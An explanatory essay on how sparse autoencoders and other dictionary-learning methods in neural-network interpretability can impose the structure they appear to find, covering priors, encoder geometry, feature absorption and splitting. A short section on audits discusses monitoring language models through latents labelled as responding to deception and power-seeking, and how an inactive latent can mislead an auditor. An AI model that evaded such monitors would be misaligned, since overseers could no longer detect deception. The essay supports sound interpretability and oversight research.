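# How interpretability methods can impose the structure they report

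## Dictionary learning, priors and what it means for structure to be imposed

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model passes each token (a word or a piece of one) through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. These numbers are unlabeled, so researchers use a family of methods called dictionary learning to break activations into parts that a person can understand. The best known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Researchers have used SAEs to find parts that respond to DNA sequences or to legal terminology. They also draw conclusions about how the parts fit together, such as that a model's concepts form a tree or that unrelated concepts lie at right angles.

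A dictionary learning method has to assume something about the parts before it can find any. Its output therefore reflects both the network and the assumption, and we can't tell from the output alone which is responsible for what. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks whether any strange SAE result reflects the network or "an SAE-imposed distortion". Answering that requires some knowledge of how the methods work.

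### Features as directions

A single neuron, which is one number in the activation, is usually hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper instead analyzes activations in terms of features, which are properties the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Each feature has a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of neurons, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

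If the directions for different features all had to be at right angles, a layer of 512 numbers could represent at most 512 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that when features occur rarely, a network can represent more of them than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. They called this superposition.

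*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number h, equal to the first minus the second. A positive h signals the first feature and a negative h the second. A decoder can read both with a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the decoder reads both as absent. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in 10,000, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. Three features fit into a plane in the same way, at 120° to one another. Any one alone can be recovered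 exactly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore causes little error only when features seldom occur together, which is the main reason for expecting sparsity.

### The dictionary and the sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning writes the activation as

x = Dz

where x is the activation, D is the dictionary, and z lists how strongly each part is present. Each column of D is a direction called an atom. There are more atoms than neurons: Bricken and colleagues concentrate on a dictionary of 4,096 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons, and their largest has 131,072. With so many more unknowns than equations, endlessly many choices of z reproduce the same x, so some assumption has to choose among them. The usual one is that most entries of z are zero.

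An SAE is a small network that learns D and a quick way of computing z together. In its standard form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix E, adds a learned offset b and sets negative results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the atoms, with an offset c. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, and the number λ sets its weight relative to the error. As Dorrell notes, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking z and lengthening the atoms to match, so the usual recipe holds every atom at length one.

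Each entry of z, with its atom, is called a latent, a deliberately neutral term because the latent may not match a feature of the network. Investigators want to know whether it does, but the two standard measurements, L0 and explained variance, do not show this. L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per input. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations, so 0 means no better than always guessing the mean and 1 means perfect reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations out of 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. All four SAE designs they tried reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the directions.

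Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although finding similar features in different models inclined them towards the first view.

### A penalty is a prior

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to try to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They modelled patches of natural images as weighted sums of learned atoms and minimised squared error plus a penalty for spreading activity across many atoms. Most of the learned atoms were small, oriented edges, much like the cells' receptive fields. The SAE loss is essentially their cost function with one of the three penalties they tried. The main difference is that an SAE's encoder computes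 the weights in one pass, whereas they solved for the weights separately for each image.

They remarked in a caption that one can read the penalty as a prior probability. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) gives the derivation, which for an SAE is as follows.

1. Suppose each activation is Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The probability of x given z is then proportional to exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²).
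2. Suppose that each strength, before anyone has seen x, follows an exponential distribution independently of the others. The probability of z is then proportional to exp(−β × the sum of the strengths), with no strength below zero.
3. By Bayes' rule the probability of z given x is proportional to the product of the two. Take the negative logarithm, multiply by 2σ², and up to a constant the result is ‖x − Dz‖² + 2σ²β‖z‖₁.

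That is the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β. Minimizing this loss means looking for the most probable code, assuming that the noise is Gaussian and the strengths are exponential and independent. Raising λ amounts to assuming that the noise is larger or the typical strength (1/β) is smaller. The match is imperfect because a one-pass encoder can only approximate the most probable code and because, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, the encoder's design adds further assumptions.

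The effect of the prior is easiest to see with a single atom. Let x be the activation along the atom and z its coefficient in the code. The loss is (x − z)² + λz, and the best z is x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, an activation of 1.0 is coded as 0.8 and an activation of 0.15 is coded as 0. So a zero in the code can mean either that there was no activation along the atom or that the activation was below the threshold of λ/2.

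Olshausen and Field found the same effect in their own data. They measured kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp central peak and long tails. Their trained atoms gave strengths with a kurtosis of 20, but random atoms already gave 7.0 before training, which they attributed to the penalty. Because the penalty alone could make a code look sparse, the evidence that the trained atoms fitted the images was the rise in kurtosis from 7.0 to 20.

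Sparsity, one of four structural priors that recur in this field, assumes that few parts are present in any one input. An orthogonality prior puts the parts at right angles, as in principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. A hierarchy prior ties the activity of one atom to that of a parent atom; *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) traces the idea to the tree-structured sparse coding of Jenatton and colleagues. An independence prior assumes that the presence of one part gives no information about the rest. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that the L1 penalty assumes independence twice, between latents and between successive tokens. The second assumption fits language poorly, since they could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance from the 500 tokens before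 it.

Choices like these fix an ontology, which here means the kinds of things and relations an analyst takes to exist in the model. The ontology of a standard SAE consists of directions with non-negative strengths, and does not include circles or trees. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Shi and colleagues describe how one-dimensional atoms can cover such a shape with many local detectors, none of which reveals the circle. An SAE can also add structure that the model may not use. Some SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, with small portions inside larger ones, so that general concepts settle in the small ones. Shi and colleagues argue that this nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance, so finding a hierarchy in the result does not establish that the model uses one.

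### When a report counts as evidence

A structure claim is a statement that a model's representations are organised in a given way. To support one, a dictionary must do more than reconstruct well. Shi and colleagues distinguish reading a feature's value from recovering its direction, and a claim about how directions relate to one another requires recovering them.

A method imposes structure when it would have reported that structure even if the model lacked it. For example, principal component analysis of natural image patches yields striped, oriented components, but the stripes come from combining a few low spatial frequencies, not from the edges in the scenes. In their 1996 experiments, Olshausen and Field found that the components looked identical for images with the same amplitude spectrum but randomised phases. Randomising the phases destroys the edges while keeping the overall balance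 of coarse and fine detail.

The general test compares two probabilities. For a structure S, take

P(method reports S | S is present) / P(method reports S | S is absent)

This is the likelihood ratio, and its denominator is the method's false-positive rate. Multiplying the prior odds of S by this ratio gives the odds of S after the report.

Suppose a method reports a tree 95% of the time when the model has one and 80% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so a report of a tree should move someone who thought a tree was 50% likely to only 54%. If the false-positive rate is 5% instead, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the same person should move to 95%. Showing that a method recovers a tree from tree-shaped data measures only the numerator, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two methods.

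Imposed structure can still be real. A method that always reports a tree is right whenever the model has one, but its report provides no evidence because the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A method with a high false-positive rate can also be informative when it doesn't report a tree. In the first case above, the method fails to report a tree with probability 0.05 if the model has one and 0.20 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is four to one against a tree.

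The ratio also depends on what "S is absent" means. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an early language model. Annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest on a given coordinate of the activation and judged whether they shared a pattern. They found one for 80% of the coordinates, 82% of random directions, and 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The ratio is nearly 6 when coordinates are compared with random sets of sentences, which is good evidence that the sentences scoring highest along a direction have something in common. It is just under 1 when coordinates are compared with random directions. The samples were small (25 coordinates and 33 random directions), but annotators found patterns slightly less often for the coordinates, so the patterns gave no reason to think the model's own coordinates were special.

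### What is at stake in an audit

Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a specific feature as one use of a good decomposition. Such monitoring has clear appeal for safety work. Shi and colleagues mention dictionaries trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers described some of the latents in these dictionaries as responding to deception and power-seeking. An auditor would like to draw conclusions from when such latents activate and when they don't.

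Whether a dictionary's structure comes from the model or the method affects what an auditor can infer from an inactive latent. A dictionary might place a "deception" latent above narrower ones for flattery, false excuses and hidden motives. If the model itself is organised that way, the auditor can monitor the general latent alone and, when it is inactive, infer that the narrower kinds of deception are absent too. If the method produced the hierarchy, that inference has no support. In either case, a general latent can fail to activate on the inputs where a more specific one activates instead. A latent can also fail to activate even when its atom points in the right direction. In a synthetic test by Bal (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, 22 features each had an atom pointing almost exactly the right way, but for 2 of them the matching latent never activated when the feature was present.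 In a degraded dictionary, that number rose to as many as 17.

If an auditor initially gives the tree a 50% chance of existing, and the method with the 80% false-positive rate then reports it, there is still a 46% chance that there is no tree. The auditor would be taking that risk by relying on the parent feature's inactivity.

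## Reading a method's assumptions off its encoder

Measuring a method's false-positive rate takes experiments, but its equations show some of what the method can and cannot report. The penalty in the loss shows part of this, and so does the encoder, which determines which activations can switch a latent on. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out from an encoder what kind of data it suits.

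### The encoder as a projection

They describe an SAE as one optimisation problem inside another. Training solves the outer problem, which is to minimise the SAE loss. The inner problem produces the code for a single activation. The encoder gives every latent a score, v = Ex + b, and then finds the closest list of numbers to v that belongs to an allowed set S:

z = the member of S with the smallest ‖z − v‖²

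This operation projects onto S, and common SAE designs differ mainly in their choice of S. Suppose three latents have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4.

- A ReLU encoder allows any list without negative numbers. The closest one is 0.9, 0.3, 0.
- A TopK encoder also limits the list to k non-zero entries. Changing a score to zero adds its square to the distance, so the closest list keeps the largest scores. With k = 1 the code is 0.9, 0, 0.
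- A JumpReLU encoder keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5 the code is again 0.9, 0, 0. This is the sum of two projections: a ReLU applied to the score minus the threshold (0.4), and a step that adds the threshold back (0.5).

### What each encoder requires of a concept

A latent's receptive field is the set of activations on which the latent is above zero. For a latent to fire for only one concept, its receptive field has to match the region of activation space that the concept occupies. The receptive field shapes that an encoder allows are therefore an assumption about the shapes of concepts. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality because someone who knows how concepts lie in the data can also design an encoder to fit them.

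A ReLU latent fires wherever e·x + b > 0, where e is its row of the matrix E. That region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but leaves it flat. Both designs therefore require concepts to be linearly separable, meaning that a single plane can divide each one from the rest. If an activation switches the latent on, so does any activation further out in the direction e, so a latent that fires at medium strengths must also fire at high ones. This matters for the "onion" features of some recurrent networks, which depend on the length of a vector as well as its direction.

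A TopK latent fires when its score is positive and fewer than k other latents have higher scores. If the latents have no individual offsets, each comparison has the form e₁·x > e₂·x, and doubling or halving x does not change the outcome. The receptive field is then one or more wedges with their points at the origin, so a latent can separate concepts by direction but not by activation strength. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input. A concept that varies along 60 independent directions needs about 60 active latents for good reconstruction, while a concept with one direction needs one, so no single k suits both. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders can activate different numbers of latents for different inputs.

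Real concepts probably violate both requirements. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model represents truth along a single direction and the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

Their own design, SpaDE, replaces directions with distances. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and its score is minus the squared distance from x to that point, times a learned factor. The encoder then outputs the list of non-negative numbers summing to 1 that is closest to the list of scores. If the factor is 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 2.0, the code is 0.7, 0.3, 0. The number of active latents can vary, and each latent is active only near its prototype. SpaDE in turn assumes that distance separates concepts.

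| Encoder | Where one latent fires | Concepts it suits | What one latent cannot pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a plane | Those that a plane can cut off, of any dimension | A cluster with others all around it |
| TopK without offsets | In wedges from the origin | Those that differ in direction and have equal dimension | One strength among several in the same direction |
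| SpaDE | Near a prototype | Those that lie far apart | A property that distant activations share |

### What the encoders missed

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions with F1 scores. A latent's precision is the share of its firings that occur on examples of the concept, and its recall is the share of the concept's examples on which it fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and a perfect score is 1.

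The simplest test used six round clusters in a plane, each standing for a concept, spaced 60° apart around the origin at alternating distances of 1 and 3 units. The three outer clusters form a triangle with the inner ones inside, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. A latent whose receptive field is a half-plane can therefore detect an inner cluster with a precision of at most one half and an F1 of at most two thirds. In the trained SAEs, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster and no more than 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

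TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, even though they differ in direction, as its encoder requires. A suitable encoder lets a latent isolate a concept, but training may not find that latent. With many active latents, TopK reached the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs by using two latents as axes for the whole plane. These axes can reproduce every point without identifying any cluster.

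A second data set had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had equal total variance but were spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK brought the error on a cluster below 20% of that cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so at k = 32 it failed on the 62- and 126-dimensional clusters. The other three designs kept the error below 20% on nearly every cluster across their settings. At one setting, the number of latents SpaDE activated for each cluster almost exactly matched the cluster's dimension.

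The same pattern appeared in trained networks, though less starkly. In a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts, SpaDE's best latents scored 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower and peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech, and TopK needed a different k for each. The comparison favoured the older designs, because Hindupur and colleagues tuned those on this data but reused SpaDE's settings from the artificial clusters. On activations from the vision model DINOv2 for ten classes of photographs, SpaDE had the highest scores throughout and reached 1 for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump.

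These results show that SAEs with similar reconstruction error can miss different concepts. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE is the better tool, because distance-based encoders suit clusters and the concepts in these tests exclude one another. Other concepts occur together, as when a sentence has both a language and a topic. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a dictionary of points cannot separate properties that add together. Suppose an activation is the sum of a language part and a topic part at right angles to each other. Any point close to the data includes some topic, so its distance from the language part alone is about the length of the topic part or more, and no point in the dictionary stands for French by itself. Covering every combination of ten languages and ten topics would take 100 points but only 20 directions.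 When Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance and the standard direction-based designs explained at least 84%.

### Concepts as regions

A latent that cannot isolate a concept alone may do so in combination with others. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs and compares it with the set on which one or more latents all fire. The latents *detect* the concept if they all fire on every input in it. They *separate* it if, in addition, no other input in the data makes them all fire. A stricter standard, *approximation*, also penalises the region where they all fire for including empty space around the concept.

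For ReLU latents, separation depends on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points in a plane is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. One latent can separate a concept exactly when the concept's hull does not touch the hull of all the other data. Several latents together can separate it under a weaker condition, that no other data lies inside the concept's hull or arbitrarily close to it. An overlap of half-spaces is always convex, so if it contains the concept it must contain the concept's whole hull, but another plane can cut away each point outside the hull.

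In the six-cluster test, no single latent can separate an inner cluster from the rest, but a group of latents firing together could. The limit Hindupur and colleagues found is therefore a limit on single latents. If a ring of activations surrounds another cluster, even a group of ReLU latents firing together can't separate the ring from that cluster, because the ring's convex hull contains it.

These theorems establish whether suitable weights exist, so Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs to see how closely trained models match the theory. In the best of ten training runs on artificial data, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405 on a surrounded cluster, and the seven top-ranked latents together had 0.887. Using five latents instead of one raised the F1 from 0.446 to 0.768 for photographs of tench, but using three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590 for sentences from one-star Yelp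 reviews.

By contrast, a single TopK latent gave the highest score of any combination on 12 of the 15 image classes and star ratings. One latent can do this because it competes with other latents, which add boundaries to the region where it fires. If the latents have offsets, that region can even be split into separate pieces. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, three latents have scores 1, 2 + x and 2 − x, and k = 2. The latent with the constant score fires at x = −2 and at x = 2 but not at x = 0, where both other latents score higher. The wedge is therefore only a first approximation for TopK encoders with offsets.

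One region can also contain another, which looks like a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues list the latents that fire on every example of a concept, then collect all the inputs on which those latents fire together. These inputs make up the smallest region the dictionary can define that contains every example of the concept. Such regions, ordered by containment, form a concept lattice, which resembles a tree except that a region can sit inside several larger regions that do not contain each other.

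Zhang and colleagues built this lattice for artificial data with 12 partly overlapping clusters. The cluster labels had no parent–child relations, but the lattice still showed a hierarchy. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70–73% of their inward neighbours. They attribute this to the geometry of the receptive fields. That is consistent with half-spaces being unbounded, since a half-space that contains an inner cluster can easily contain whatever lies beyond it. An analyst who took the outer clusters for subtypes of the inner ones would be mistaking a property of the encoder for a property of the data.

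The reverse happened with the language model Gemma-2-2B. Tokens that begin with "st" are by definition a subset of those that begin with "s". Across 36 SAEs, Zhang and colleagues matched each prefix with the most selective latent that fired on 70% of its tokens. Of 58,104 nested pairs of prefixes, only 0.8% had latents whose regions were nested in the same way. In 39%, both prefixes were matched with the same latent. This shows that human labels and a dictionary's regions can be ordered quite differently. It does not show that the SAEs destroyed a hierarchy in Gemma, because the nesting comes from English spelling and Gemma may not represent it.

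The Gemma experiment also connects the TopK constraint to feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. In one TopK SAE, the latent for an initial "s" missed 682 tokens, and a latent for "st" fired on 306 of them. The "st" latent also fired on "estanding", so it was not simply a narrower version of the "s" latent. In the TopK SAEs, the general latent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed but did not fire because k other latents scored higher.

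### Concepts that curve

Receptive fields describe when a latent fires. When it fires, it always adds some amount of one fixed direction, which suits a concept that varies only in strength better than it suits a date or a colour.

Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed in one quantity, such as "They are 30 years old" with different ages, and plotted the activations at layer 19. Besides the circle of weekdays, they found years on a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. Mathematicians call such curves and surfaces manifolds. These manifolds affect the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation step by step from the centre of the Wednesday examples to that of the Thursday examples, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

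An SAE can represent a manifold globally or locally. It captures the manifold globally if a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it. The group should have no more atoms than the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold, which is two for a circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove that low reconstruction error leads to global capture if the dictionary contains atoms that span this space and the overlap between any two atoms in the dictionary (the cosine of the angle between them) is below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the dimension of the space. For a circle, this limit is one third. The proof uses an idealised encoder that can give atoms negative strengths. An ordinary SAE cannot, so two atoms reach only a wedge of the plane, and a circle centred on the SAE's offset needs at least three.

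In local capture, or tiling, different atoms represent different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call it shattering when these stretches barely overlap, so that one atom stops firing about where the next starts. They call a mixed regime dilution when several redundant atoms fire at each point, the groups of atoms overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

In an artificial test, they embedded 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of positions on four of these manifolds. TopK SAEs with 512 atoms came closest to global capture when k was about 4. Lower values of k split the manifolds among unrelated groups of atoms, and higher values diluted them. The sparsity setting alone can therefore change how the same manifold appears in a dictionary.

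For Llama, they trained five SAE designs and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added atoms one at a time, best first, and measured how much of the manifold the selected atoms could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the manifold's dimension, then levelled off, which indicates dilution. On the helix of years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

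Good reconstruction preserves the manifold, because Dz is close to x and the full code still holds the position along the curve. But someone who read the latents one by one would see digits and decades, and might conclude that the model sorts years into categories. The encoder's assumptions also affect where the divisions fall. Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around the days of the week by the most active latent. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, and SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues would predict.

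Researchers can sometimes reassemble a manifold afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues modelled statistically which latents tend to fire together and which exclude one another, and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias from one SAE's codes. Comparing the atoms' directions did not reveal such groups, since atoms that cover different parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions. The researchers regard their method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

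### A short procedure

Before drawing a conclusion about structure from a dictionary, an analyst can take three steps on paper.

1. Write down the constraint, which means the allowed set S and whatever the decoder fixes.
2. Name the data that the constraint suits, by working out where a single latent can fire and what it can contribute.
3. Name a plausible structure that the constraint cannot express, and work out what the method would return in its place.

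Requiring strengths to be non-negative suits properties that are either absent or present to some degree, such as "this text is in French", but it prevents a single latent from representing an axis with a meaning at each end. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the examples of male versus female and positive versus negative sentiment, and argues that a non-negative code either splits such an axis between two latents or loses one end. The paper instead allows negative strengths, so that one latent can represent both ends.

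Suppose an ordinary SAE has one latent for praise and another for complaint, and someone concludes that the model represents the two as separate features. The SAE would need two latents even if the model represented both on a single axis, so finding two is hardly evidence of separate features. The angle between the two latents' atoms is more informative, because a single axis would produce atoms that point in nearly opposite directions.

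## Working out what the sparsity penalty produces by itself

The encoder determines where a latent can fire. When several dictionaries fit the data equally well, the sparsity penalty determines which has the lowest loss. That dictionary can be arranged quite differently from the network's features, even when there are only two of them.

### A feature that occurs only with another

Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the network's feature for "dog" and c is what the network adds for "labrador". Suppose p is always present at strength 1, and c is present at strength 1 with probability q. Every activation is then either p or p + c.

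The obvious dictionary has p and c as its atoms. Leaving out the factor λ, its L1 cost is 1 for an ordinary dog and 2 for a labrador. Now replace the atom c with (p + c)/√2, which lies halfway between the two features and also has length one. This atom reproduces a labrador by itself at a strength of √2, so the p latent can stay at zero. The average costs are

atoms p and c: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 2 = 1 + q

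atoms p and (p + c)/√2: (1 − q) × 1 + q × √2 = 1 + 0.414q

At q = 0.3, the average L1 norm is 1.3 for the first dictionary and 1.124 for the second. Both dictionaries have two atoms and reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the second has the lower loss for any positive λ. It also has the lower L0 (1 instead of 1.3), so its loss would still be lower with a penalty on the number of active latents.

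Someone who inspected the dictionary with the lower sparsity penalty would misjudge both how the two features are related and the angle between them. The "dog" latent is off whenever the "labrador" latent fires. Activation coverage, the share of a child latent's firings on which its supposed parent also fires, is therefore 0%, although every labrador in the data is a dog. The two atoms are also 45° apart, although the features are at right angles.

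A real SAE would put a feature that never switches off into its offset. The comparison still holds if p is present only some of the time, because neither dictionary incurs a penalty when p and c are both absent. It can fail if c often occurs without p. The second dictionary then leaves half of c's squared length unexplained, because strengths can't be negative and so nothing can cancel the p in (p + c)/√2. This dictionary lowers the penalty without adding reconstruction error only because one feature is nested inside the other, so the penalty hides the kind of relation that an analyst of hierarchies is looking for.

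### Absorption and splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and named it feature absorption. For example, their latent for an initial S did not fire on words such as "short" that had their own latent. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. This fits the calculation, since a wider dictionary has more atoms available for specific cases and a sparser one gains more from switching the general latent off.

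They also studied feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. To detect it, they trained classifiers that could use only k latents. For words starting with L, increasing k from one to two raised the F1 score sharply, which suggests that each latent covered only some of those words. For N, the second latent made little difference. Splitting, too, was more common in sparser SAEs.

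The same arithmetic explains splitting. Suppose every dog in the data belongs to one of n breeds, so that each activation is p plus one of n breed directions. A dictionary of the network's own features would need n + 1 atoms and incur a penalty of 2 per input. A dictionary with one atom per breed, each pointing halfway between p and that breed's direction, needs only n atoms and incurs a penalty of 1.414, but it has no "dog" latent. A dictionary with room for a single atom would place it close to p, so an analyst who trained both would see "dog" split into breeds in the larger one. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII.

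Features that merely happen to occur together can also fuse into one latent. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical SAE as a remedy for these effects, gives the example of a "red triangle" latent instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". In an SAE with spare latents, this fusion lowers L0 without reducing accuracy.

With a strong enough penalty, the specific latents can disappear instead of the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this happens for a penalty of λ per active latent. In their model, each child is a shared parent direction of length one plus α times a direction of its own, and k children are present at once. A dictionary of children reproduces the activation exactly at a cost of λk. A dictionary with only the parent costs λ, plus a squared error of α²k for the missing details. The parent alone is cheaper when

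λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 when two children are present and 0.6 when six are. There is no threshold when only one is present, because a child atom adds no more to the sparsity penalty than the parent atom does and leaves no error. The formula compares only these two dictionaries, and trained SAEs sometimes kept a mixture of parent and child atoms. Even so, the formula implies that λ can determine whether a dictionary contains "fruit" or "apple, banana, pear" when the network represents both.

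Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also call the loss of the children "absorption", although in earlier usage the parent goes missing. Readers should therefore check whether the word refers to the atoms a dictionary contains or to the inputs on which a latent fires.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

These examples compare particular dictionaries, whereas Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. The theory covers the standard L1 loss with non-negative strengths and atoms of length one. Dorrell leaves out the encoder and assumes that each activation has the best possible code.

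Take two latents, A and B, whose atoms meet at an angle θ. Divide B's strength on each input by its average over all inputs, including those where it is off. If the dictionary is optimal, then on at least one input where A is off,

B's strength / B's average strength ≥ 1 − cos θ

The full condition applies to all the other latents jointly. The list of their 1 − cos θ values must lie in the convex hull of the lists of their relative strengths, with one list for each input where A is off. When the condition fails, some small change to the code lowers the loss, so training tends to move away from that code.

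Let A be "dog" and B be "labrador", and suppose that 20% of inputs contain dogs and 30% of those dogs are labradors. With the network's own features as atoms, θ is 90° and the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is 0 because "labrador" never fires while "dog" is off, so the true dictionary fails the condition. After absorption, θ is 45° and the right-hand side is 0.29. The "labrador" latent now fires on 6% of inputs, always with "dog" off, at about 17 times its average strength over all inputs, so the pair easily meets the condition.

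In general, if B fires only while A is active, the left-hand side is 0 and the condition holds only if θ is 0, meaning the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains one latent that fires only when another does. Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by turning nested features into mutually exclusive ones. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with one leftover category, such as "dogs that are not labradors". Features that occur rarely and independently satisfy the condition at any angle, and so do mutually exclusive categories if at least half of the inputs belong to none of them.

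A feature that varies widely while every latent is off can stay in the reconstruction error indefinitely, so its absence from the dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it. A feature nested within a broader one can't stay in the error, because training pulls the broader latent's atom towards it. For example, if the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, tilting the "dog" atom towards the labrador direction lowers the loss, even if the network keeps the two directions at right angles. The atom of a broad latent may therefore point partly towards its most common special cases.

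The theory also explains a pattern that Sun and colleagues (2025) found in Gemma 2. Some latents fired on 10 to 50% of tokens and came in pairs with opposite atoms, and the pairs disappeared when strengths could be negative. Dorrell solves the case where data vary along a single line. With a small λ, one latent is enough if the variable is at its minimum for more than half of the inputs. Otherwise the best code uses two latents with opposite atoms, however many are available. This explains why the paired latents never fired on more than half of the tokens. As with the latents for praise and complaint, such a pair may come from a single axis.

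Given unlimited atoms, the sparsity penalty also favours splitting until there is one atom for each ray, meaning each straight line outwards from the offset on which data lie. If an input activates two atoms, a single new atom pointing straight at that input can reproduce it with a smaller total strength, because a straight path is shorter than a bent one. Activations closer to the offset than λ activate no atoms. When Dorrell trained 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, only four became active, one for each arm. Activations from a language model are unlikely to fall on so few rays, so the number of categories in a dictionary depends heavily on how many atoms the experimenter allowed.

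### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with ordinary web text. Among the 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the about 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced some. Applying the SAE to other layers produced no violations at layers 7 and 9, 22 at layer 6, and 146 at layer 4.

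The violations at other layers were all strict hierarchies, and those on other kinds of text show that such hierarchies can be misleading. One latent responds to foreign words inside English text. On French Wikipedia it fires almost everywhere, so latents for ordinary grammatical words fire only while it is active. On the web text, one of those grammatical latents had fired 2,129 times, and the foreign-word latent was off for 2,115 of them. On Python code, a latent that normally responds to islands and beaches fired only where a latent for stray spaces was also active. An analyst who measured coverage on code alone could mistake the island latent for a more specific version of the stray-space latent.

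The test is easy to pass. A single token with the child on and the parent off can be enough, so a pair with 99% coverage may pass. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, and trained SAEs do not always reach the optimum it describes. Still, the result supports the prediction that a standard SAE will show no strict nesting on data like its training data, and it provides a simple warning that a dictionary no longer fits the data it is applied to.

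Splitting is therefore no evidence that a network lacks hierarchies. Suppose a network represents each labrador as "dog" plus something specific to labradors. A sufficiently wide SAE at its optimum will return separate breeds. It will also return separate breeds if the network has no general "dog" feature and represents each breed by an unrelated direction. The result is about equally likely in both cases, so seeing separate breeds should barely change an analyst's view of whether the network has a general "dog" feature.

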